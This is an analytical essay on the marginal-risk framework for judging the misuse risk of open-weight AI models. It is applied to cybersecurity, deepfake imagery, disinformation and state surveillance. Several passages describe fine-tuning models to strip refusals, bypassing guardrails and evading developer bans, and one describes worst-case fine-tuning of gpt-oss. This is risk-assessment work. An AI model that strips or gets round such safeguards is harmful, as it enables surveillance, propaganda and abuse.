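# The Marginal-Risk Framework for Open AI Models, Applied to State Surveillance

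## How the marginal-risk framework works

The marginal-risk framework is a six-step procedure for judging how much danger a downloadable AI model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), during an argument over whether governments should restrict such models. Sayash Kapoor works at Princeton and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. Their 23 co-authors came from universities, companies and civil-society groups, including some that release open-weight models, such as Meta and EleutherAI.

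A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the code and training data private or attaches a licence forbidding certain uses, and closed otherwise. They draw the line at the weights because a developer who publishes them gives up control over who uses the model and for what. They admit that this division is crude. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) had described a gradient, from Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, through GPT-4, which OpenAI offered only as a service, to GPT-NeoX, which came with weights, data and code.

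That earlier text was a ten-author brief for policymakers, published in December 2023. Two months before, President Biden had signed an executive order telling the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The full paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *Position* (2024), followed on 27 February 2024, a week after the NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions on the subject. In July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published it as a position paper, a category for papers that argue a view.

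The authors thought the two sides were not addressing each other's arguments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), their summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), gives an example. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at what open-weight models could tell someone who wanted to build a biological weapon, and advised against letting model weights spread. They had not checked how much of the same information was on the internet. Teams at RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Those results are poor evidence about today's models, but the original argument was flawed whatever the results, because it lacked that comparison.

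### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to five properties.

Open models are more broadly accessible than closed ones, since limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Meta released its first LLaMA model in March 2023 only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked almost immediately. Users can also customize open models more deeply. They can compress a model to fit smaller machines, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a developer has trained into a model, though this also works on some closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

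The third property is that users can run the model locally, so a hospital or bank can use it on its own hardware without sending confidential data to anyone. The fourth is that the developer cannot recall the model. It can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working and users can pass them on. The last is that the developer cannot see what people do with the model, although this depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts open-weight models for customers knows which models it is running and could help the developer monitor them, but when users run a model locally, there is no hosting company to help.

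This account is still accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards on open-weight models remain much easier to remove than those on closed models, and malicious actors may also be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

The framework defines marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models "increase societal risk by intentional misuse" beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. In other words, it is the risk with the open-weight model minus the risk without it. The framework has no formula or units, and it describes risk in words like "low" and "considerable".

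The definition covers only intentional misuse, in which somebody uses the model to do harm. It excludes cases such as a model giving a well-meaning doctor bad advice, and a footnote also excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over.

Analysts have some choice about which baseline to subtract. They can use older technology, such as web search or photo-editing software, or the closed models already on the market. They can also use a hypothetical baseline in which the same model has a more restricted release, for instance through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers without holding the weights.

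The choice of baseline can determine whether an open model appears to add much risk. In spear-phishing, for example, a scammer writes a fraudulent email tailored to its recipient. Bommasani and colleagues point out that open and closed models can both write such emails, so an open-weight model seems to add little risk compared with a closed one. But compared with typing each message by hand, the same model might save a scammer a great deal of labour. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Users get around the safeguards on closed models too, so an analyst who compares the two has to examine how well those safeguards work.

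### The six steps

The procedure comes from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system, how, and with what means.

In the **threat identification** step, the analyst names one misuse vector and describes who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers who discuss "cybersecurity risk" often lump together separate threats, such as writing malware and finding flaws in software. Specifying the actor matters just as much, because a lone hacker and a state-sponsored group have different methods and budgets. This step produces a scenario specific enough for comparison.

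**Existing risk.** Next, the analyst establishes how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models. A few examples of past attacks are a start, but the analyst should also get some sense of the problem's scale and social impact. This provides a baseline for measuring any increase.

**Existing defenses.** In this step, the analyst identifies the defenses already in place against an attacker and assesses how well they work. Some are technical, such as spam filters, and others are legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. Someone misusing an open-weight model would still have to get past these defenses.

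**Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst then asks what the open-weight model changes. It may change nothing, as when a language model repeats biological information already on Wikipedia. It may add to a threat that existing defenses still catch, since an email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. But it may also make a new harm possible, or produce an old one in such quantity that the defenses fail. The paper's example of the latter is AI-generated child abuse imagery, which could overwhelm the police units that investigate it.

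**Ease of defense.** The analyst also estimates how far new or improved defenses could reduce the added risk. Open-weight models may help, for example by detecting machine-written disinformation. A large added risk that is easy to defend against calls for a different response from an equally large one with no foreseeable defense.

**Uncertainty and assumptions.** Last, the analyst lists the assumptions behind the verdict: how fast models will improve, how far the cost of running them will fall, how quickly attackers will adapt, and whether untried defenses will work. Readers who disagree with the verdict can then find the assumption they reject.

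The authors scored seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and judged six incomplete. None of the seven types of misuse the studies covered was surveillance by governments.

### Two cases, two verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases of their own. They call both analyses preliminary.

In the first case, attackers use a model to find vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. The attackers might be individuals, small groups or state-sponsored teams. The existing risk was high because an attacker needs only one of the flaws a defender has to guard against, and because automated tools for finding flaws were already available. Fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it breaks, have existed for decades, and the attack toolkit Metasploit is free. Defenders layer their protections so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system,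 run the same search tools on their own systems, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

The paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open-weight models. Advertisements on the dark web promised such tools, but it was unclear whether they used open-weight models. Closed models did not appear much safer. Their developers can monitor users, but a request to find a flaw in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from a security engineer or a thief. In a test, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both identified a recently disclosed vulnerability in a piece of code. Defense also looked manageable, because defenders have better access to their own systems and could use the models themselves. Google had already built language models into its malware-scanning service. The paper judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that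 defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically.

The second case is digitally altered intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. Their makers are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and the targets range from acquaintances to celebrities. This harm also predates foundation models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with techniques simpler than foundation models. Social media platforms could limit the spread of the images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated takedowns across platforms, but the software for making them ran on ordinary devices and was too widely distributed to contain.

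At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues found a good deal of evidence in this case. Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it. Developers of closed image models can enforce guardrails against such pictures, but users can easily get around the guardrails on open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues cited real incidents with identifiable harm to victims. Defense looked hard because many of the models run on a laptop or a phone and nobody can withdraw them. They thought a crackdown on models tailored to this purpose, and on distribution of the images, was feasible and warranted, but they doubted how far new laws would reach into anonymous or encrypted channels. They judged the marginal risk considerable.

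Open models received a "low" marginal-risk verdict for finding software vulnerabilities but not for faked nude images, and three differences explain why. Faked nudes had documented victims, while there was no known successful use of open models in cyberattacks. Closed models also offer more protection against faked nudes, because a developer can recognise a request for a nude picture of a real person far more easily than a criminal request to check some code. And a company can use a bug-finding model on its own software, whereas the woman in a faked photograph gains nothing from having the image generator herself. The inability to recall open weights doesn't explain the different verdicts, because it applies to both cases. The "low" verdict was less secure, because it relied on an absence of known attacks and a forecast about defenders.

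The 2024 verdict on cybersecurity is now out of date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reported that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests included vulnerability research, and the open-weight models were much cheaper to run. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. One of its senior officials expects AI to favour attackers over defenders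 in the short term, which goes against the assumption behind the 2024 verdict.

It is harder to say how much of this is marginal risk in the strict sense, because the NCSC does not separate attacks that used open-weight models from those that used resold access. It also says that the weaknesses under attack are familiar and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Still, attackers are plainly using open-weight models, and the authors had no evidence of that in 2024.

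### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues state three limits of the framework. First, it does not determine whether a model should be released, because it has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of release or counting what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Second, it covers only known risks. Third, it can show that several parties need to act together, but it does not ensure that they do. To reduce altered intimate imagery, for instance, model developers would have to coordinate with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where users share customized image models.

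Their advice to governments follows the framework's steps in order. Public funders should pay for research into marginal risk and keep it independent of developers' interests. Once that research has reduced the uncertainty, policymakers can consider further intervention if the marginal risk is significant enough, such as better protecting the targets of attacks. Meanwhile, they should check how proposed rules would affect open developers, who could do little to meet a requirement to control how others use their models.

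One objection to this sequence is that if nobody can recall a model, evidence of harm that arrives after its release comes too late to keep it closed. The marginal-risk framework's preference for downstream measures partly answers this, since a company can still patch its software and a platform can still remove images after the weights are out. But these measures work only where somebody downstream is able and willing to act. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related criticism that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, because users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further. It proposes repeating the evaluation when specified triggers occur.

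Evaluations often omit even the release-day comparison. According to the same document, most still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states, citing Kapoor and colleagues, that it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models will add to the risk from closed ones.

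## What the paper found on disinformation, and what has been learned since

Kapoor and colleagues scored someone else's analysis of disinformation rather than doing their own. They did the same for six other misuse vectors: spear-phishing, cybersecurity, biosecurity, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. For each vector, they picked one earlier study that discussed openness and marked each of the six steps in their framework as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent.

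The paper found six of the seven studies incomplete, with the worst gap at the framework's fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. It found no such evidence in the studies of phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, and only some in those of voice cloning and intimate imagery.

The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse material. They measured a baseline and found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and explained why its watermarks offered little protection. Together, these findings showed what the open-weight models had changed.

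Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study can be incomplete without being flawed. Studies did not have to compare open-weight models with anything to be selected, so some of the seven were missing analysis that their authors never intended to do. An incomplete study leaves the marginal risk unknown, and that risk could be large. For example, the study of intimate imagery was incomplete, but when Kapoor and colleagues analyzed that misuse vector themselves, they judged the marginal risk considerable.

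The paper reached no such verdict on disinformation. It supports the conclusion that the study it scored had not shown open-weight models to make disinformation worse, but not the conclusion that open-weight models make no difference. Showing that would require measuring the harm with and without the models, with enough data to rule out a difference worth worrying about.

### What Musser calculated

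The disinformation study was Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how much money a language model would save a propagandist who needs many short social media posts.

Without a language model, a worker who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w/L* per post. Musser took both numbers from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

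With a model, the worker checks drafts instead of writing. Suppose that checking is *α* times as fast as writing, that a fraction *p* of the drafts is usable, and that each draft costs *IC* to generate. The model then saves money when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Generating a draft costs 2.4 cents at most, usually far less than the labour, so the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. A worker who can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post breaks even if one draft in four is usable. Nobody had measured *α* for propagandists, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI and drew 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain values. On average, the break-even point was 25% of drafts being usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%.

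If 75% of the model's outputs were usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million, or two thirds of the cost of writing the tweets. The interval around that estimate runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of that size have occurred. Musser estimates from Twitter's public data that actors linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets.

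Musser then compared open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of a closed model can ban propagandists, who lose perhaps half an hour to two hours of work each time they get round a ban. If their only alternative is writing by hand, the developer can wipe out the whole $3 million saving from using the model by catching about 4% of outputs. But if propagandists can switch to an open-weight model that produces usable drafts 70% of the time, against 75% for the closed one, the most that monitoring can cost them falls to about $740,000 (interval: $44,000 to $3.0 million).

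Musser estimated that training a model from scratch, at roughly the cost of GPT-3, would save money compared with fine-tuning an open-weight one only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. So even a wealthy state would have little financial reason to build its own model for disinformation if it could download one.

### The score and the central objection

Kapoor and colleagues found that Musser clearly addressed the first step, describing the threat, and the last, laying out the assumptions. They gave partial credit for existing risk because Musser counted the posts that Chinese and Russian operations produce without asking whether they influence anyone. They marked existing defenses as absent because Musser mentioned the efforts of platforms and model developers but didn't assess how well they work. For ease of defense, they acknowledged the comparison between monitored and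 unmonitored models but found no discussion of what platforms could do, such as detecting accounts that behave alike or improving the tests that screen out bots.

They also marked evidence of marginal risk as absent. Musser did subtract a closed-model baseline, but the result is a saving in dollars. A cheaper campaign does more harm only if there is demand for the extra posts, they get past the platforms' defenses, and they affect the people who read them. Musser cited research in which text written by GPT-3 changed readers' opinions, but did not show that the other two conditions would hold.

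Kapoor and colleagues' central objection is that distributing disinformation, which includes maintaining fake profiles and evading moderation, probably costs more than writing it. If writing took up a fifth of a propagandist's budget, for example, a 70% saving on writing would cut the total by only 14%.

Musser had already conceded much of this, noting that maintaining accounts may cost far more than producing content. The model leaves out that cost because it describes an established outlet that has already paid for its accounts. This is reasonable as long as the accounts stay open, but platforms keep closing them, and the outlet then has to pay for new ones. Neither side estimated the cost of distribution.

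### Campaigns caught in the act

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. The plan included hostile comments online and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

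OpenAI's investigators found matching posts on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. Hardly anyone had seen them. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

The user's unit had little more success elsewhere. Across all its work, including the Takaichi campaign, it reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify everything the user wrote, but officials have little reason to understate the success of their own work.

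ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the Takaichi campaign, but nobody outside the campaign knows what replaced ChatGPT, so the case does not prove that open-weight models defeat the safeguards on closed ones. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own hardware. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing connects those models to the Takaichi posts. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI could say only that its own models did not appear to have made them. The planners may have used an open-weight model, another company's closed model, or their own staff, since the user said that province alone had 300 operators.

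The poor engagement also does not prove that open-weight models are harmless here. There is no record of how the same unit would have performed without AI, and counts of shares and comments do not measure the effect of abuse aimed at a single dissident. OpenAI also has only a partial view. It sells closed models and sees what its own users type, so its records would not include a campaign that ran entirely on local models.

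The same report includes a clearer comparison. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. One account had more than 600,000 followers, and its tweet got over 150,000 views. Another had 827 followers, and its tweet got 57 views. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but they fit the objection well, because the model wrote the tweets but their reach depended on the accounts that posted them.

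Language models can also help with distribution. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and had it edit reports on keeping accounts alive and avoiding detection. If AI lowers the cost of distribution as well, Musser's figures leave out part of the saving. Still, most of the operators' posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement.

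Better writing may also get disinformation published in places that fake accounts can't reach. In its February report, OpenAI describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write long articles on African politics. African news sites published many of them under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist, and the operation did better there than on social media.

All of these operators used a closed model for at least part of their work. The Chinese groups in the June report reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, although they could have downloaded Chinese open-weight models for free. OpenAI does not know why they used ChatGPT instead. Musser had suggested that propagandists might choose the easiest model to adopt even when an open-weight model was cheaper. These groups did not need an open-weight model, which is modest evidence that one would have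 added little to what they could already do.

### How persuasive are the models?

A propagandist who solved the problem of reaching an audience would still need persuasive content. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how well AI models persuade people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in studies where 19 models, open-weight and closed, argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their average with that of a control group who had no such conversation.

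They also tried to make small open-weight models more persuasive. Further training on about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. They succeeded with a reward model, a second model they had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That was about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model, at 8.6 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o did better, at 11.8.

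Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass developers' safeguards. Their result does not quite show this, because the small model caught up with a closed model by using a reward model that was also closed, a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An open-weight reward model might work just as well, but they did not test one.

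Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a different baseline, ordinary political advertising. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people for the first of two experiments. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition, and some discussed the question with one of four closed models. Compared with the unrelated video, the human advocate raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the models raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for the models and 5.9 for the human advocate, but the human figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study because the video failed to play.

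The comparison favours the models somewhat, since a conversation holds people's attention for longer than a short video, but it is still a real baseline. In the first experiment, the closed models agreed to do the persuading in every conversation. If a closed model will argue for a policy on request, an open-weight model's lack of safeguards gives a propagandist little extra help with that task. The remaining advantage is freedom from monitoring and bans, which Musser priced.

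Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the effect sizes may understate what is possible now. The bigger doubt is whether the effects carry over to real life, because both teams recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose to sit through a long political argument with a machine, and they call this a critical bottleneck. Their conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, but most of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed relied on posts, comments and articles. As in Musser's cost model, the difficulty is getting people to see the content and give it their attention.

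### Baselines in 2026

Evaluations have improved since 2024, but unevenly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases its complaint that most of them lack systematic baselines on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which is limited evidence of practice in 2026. It also cites recent research that adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with both open and closed baselines.

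Two studies of persuasion each cover part of the comparison needed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared open-weight models with closed ones but not with human campaign material, while Chen and colleagues included human campaign material but no open-weight models. An experiment with all three would still measure only persuasion. To estimate the marginal risk of disinformation, researchers would also need to know how much it costs to get each kind of content to a real audience.

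## What governments can already do without open models

Kapoor and colleagues did not include state surveillance among the seven misuse vectors they examined, although one of the studies they scored had mentioned it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. Their summary listed, as one danger, that models could help malicious actors carry out "coercive population surveillance". Kapoor and colleagues scored the study only on cybersecurity.

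Seger and colleagues gave state surveillance one short paragraph. They described governments using face and voice recognition, predictive policing and cheap automated analysis of large amounts of data, and thought authoritarian governments were the most likely to do this. They didn't separate what a government could do with downloaded weights from what it could do with any other AI, so the paragraph would probably have scored badly on evidence of marginal risk.

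The framework's method may still apply to state surveillance, even though its list of vectors leaves it out. Its first step already requires analysts to specify the attacker, which can be a state-sponsored group, but Kapoor and colleagues never work through a case in which a government targets its own citizens.

Governments differ in what they can get without open-weight models, so "a government" is too vague an actor for the framework's first step. A state with its own AI industry, such as China, can order what it needs from domestic companies. A state without one can buy surveillance systems abroad if someone will sell them. A local police force or contractor has a small budget and few engineers, and may work under a dictatorship or in a democracy whose courts can stop it.

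Facial recognition cameras rely on computer vision, which was in wide commercial use before the boom in generative AI. Language models matter most for reading social media posts, private messages, police reports and court files.

### Cameras and unrest

The best measurements of existing risk concern face recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 incidents of unrest from news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchases and found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make face-recognition AI.

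Police bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time. Using only the variation in unrest that local weather helped predict raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

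It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, since the places with the most unrest also bought the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. Leaving out the control variables, they estimated

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

Here "AI" is the stock of face-recognition contracts that the local police had built up by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that weather conditions predict. All quantities are in standard deviations. The researchers found *b* to be 0.92 and *c* to be −0.23, so an extra standard deviation of AI removed about a quarter of the weather's effect. A combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras removed more than half. Similar AI at hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference, which counts against the explanation that well-run, modern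 prefectures have less unrest anyway.

The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and significant only at the 10% level in the main version. Prefectures also chose how much to buy, so heavy buyers may have differed from the others in ways the study missed. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that Chinese police had a working tool of repression years before Meta released LLaMA.

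Other states could buy such tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, ahead of the United States with 215. Strong democracies imported more than autocracies and weak democracies, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China (2.2 deals on average) than from the United States (0.8), while strong democracies bought more from the United States (2.4) than from China (1.6).

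Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. An earlier version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, found the same tendency among those that lacked AI investment at home. So importing states had a supplier for cameras and face recognition. The data end in 2021, before language models were in wide use, so they show little about how easily these states could buy systems for reading text. The data also come largely from company announcements and count a small deal the same as a large one.

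### Language models in Chinese policing, courts and censorship

For text, the most detailed account is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to trace how Chinese authorities use language models.

In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city and helps the police find suspects. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said their own DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements. Prosecutors in Shanghai began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor who disagrees with the system's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and submit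 a form for approval.

The use of DeepSeek does not prove that any of this depended on open weights. That depends on what the agency would have done if nobody had published them. A court would probably have turned to iFlyTek, the Chinese company that built Shanghai's case-handling system, which launched in 2019 and checks evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlyTek's own language model, Spark.

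Baidu sells a platform that runs on its own Ernie models and will install it on a customer's servers. A Chinese agency can therefore use it for censorship and keep its data in-house without downloading an open-weight model. Baidu has little reason to object, since Chinese law requires online platforms to censor.

For a ministry or a big-city police force in China, open weights probably affect cost and speed more than what is possible. Speed may still matter, since Hangzhou and Weiyuan made their announcements within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, and DeepSeek was the first language model that prosecutors in Guizhou province adopted. Smaller agencies may have been able to afford the technology because the model was free. But political fashion could also explain the rush of announcements, and Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate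 what their systems can do.

The Chinese government funds AI models in minority languages that companies have little incentive to support. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, and China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. The government may save money by adapting open-weight models, but it was already funding this kind of language software before capable open-weight models existed.

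Ryan and colleagues think generative AI is still at an early stage in China's city surveillance systems. They judge that AI in the courts worsens existing threats, but find it hard to say whether it creates new ones. Although they don't use the term, this is a claim about the marginal risk of AI in general, so the share of that risk due to open weights must be smaller.

### When the government makes the law

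The third step, on existing defenses, is harder to apply to a state. In the cases that Kapoor and colleagues worked through, somebody is trying to stop the attacker. "Misuse" and "defense" arguably both assume that a lawful authority is on the victim's side. If a government writes a law that lets it read its citizens' messages, reading them is not misuse under that law, and the police and courts that an analyst would normally count as defenses are carrying out the surveillance.

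China fits this description closely. The Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts. The courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, for a conviction rate of 99.7%. Shanghai's prosecutors do not tell defense lawyers what data or algorithms the case-handling system uses. Ryan and colleagues write that the risks of AI-driven injustice are "embedded in the system itself rather than the result of individual misuses". They are describing Chinese justice, not criticising the marginal-risk framework, but their point supports the objection.

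The framework can partly accommodate state surveillance. Its definition of marginal risk does not tie misuse to domestic law, so an analyst can judge a government by international human rights law instead. Defenses can also mean anything that protects the people under surveillance, such as encrypted messaging, foreign journalists or a foreign AI company that refuses to help.

This makes the third step usable, but existing defenses in China are weak. In 2022 the police tracked down Covid lockdown protesters, including some who had covered their faces. Coded language and satire work better against censors, and companies still advertise for human reviewers who can recognise them. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for those reviewers, which would weaken this defense too.

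The defense against state surveillance that open weights most directly remove is a foreign company's refusal to help. Kapoor and colleagues count it as a benefit of open-weight models that developers who adapt them can decide for themselves what behavior is acceptable. A police force with its own copy has the same freedom. How much this adds to what the police could already do depends on whether a domestic company would have helped anyway and whether local courts would have stepped in. Losing the foreign company's refusal therefore matters most in authoritarian states, and much less where the police answer to independent judges.

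### Screening a million posts a day

The marginal risk of open models depends on the baseline they are compared with. Suppose an agency wants to check one million social media posts a day for criticism of the government. At ten seconds a post, human readers would need about 2,800 hours, or roughly 350 people working eight-hour shifts. In ASPI's sample of Chinese job advertisements, the most common pay for content reviewers was about $420 to $840 a month, or about $2.40 to $4.80 an hour for a 176-hour month.

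A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 200 tokens a post, including the model's short answer, the job takes 200 million tokens a day. Prices vary widely between models, so this estimate assumes that a closed service charges 50 cents per million tokens. It also assumes that the local model runs around the clock on two rented graphics processors, and that the pair can process the required 2,300 or so tokens a second. Seger and colleagues put the rent for such a pair at about $4 an hour in 2023, and it may well be lower now.

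| Method | Main assumptions | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 10 seconds a post, $2.40 to $4.80 an hour | $6,700 to $13,300 |
| Closed service | 200 tokens a post, $0.50 per million tokens | $100 |
| Local open-weight model | Two processors, $4 an hour for the pair | $96 |

The local model costs about 99% less than human readers and $4 a day less than the closed service. If both AI options cost ten times as much, the local model would still save at least 85% compared with human readers and almost nothing compared with the closed service. The agency, the posts and the model are the same in both comparisons, so the difference in savings comes from the choice of baseline.

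The right baseline is what the agency would have done without the open-weight model. A Chinese ministry could have bought a domestic product, so the model adds little. A small force that no AI company will serve would have had to hire human readers. If it could never have afforded 350 of them, the model gives it a new ability.

These costs don't account for the model's mistakes. If the model flagged 1% of posts, people would need to check 10,000 a day, which is about 28 hours of work, so the agency would still need a few reviewers. It would also miss any criticism the model failed to flag.

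Lower surveillance costs do not necessarily mean more harm, and the same is true of the savings Musser estimates for propaganda. But while propaganda has to find an audience, a surveillance agency needs officers to act on the results and access to the posts, and many governments already have both.

### The moving baseline

The baseline also changes over time. If an analyst counts earlier open-weight models as existing technology, every release raises the baseline for the next one.

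Suppose each new open-weight model cuts the cost of screening posts by 20% compared with the one before. An analyst who assesses each release only against the previous one will find a modest change every time and miss the 89% fall in cost over ten releases.

OpenAI made this comparison before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The two gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. To find out what a malicious user might achieve, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to the decision to release the models. After its release, gpt-oss became part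 of the baseline for the next developer.

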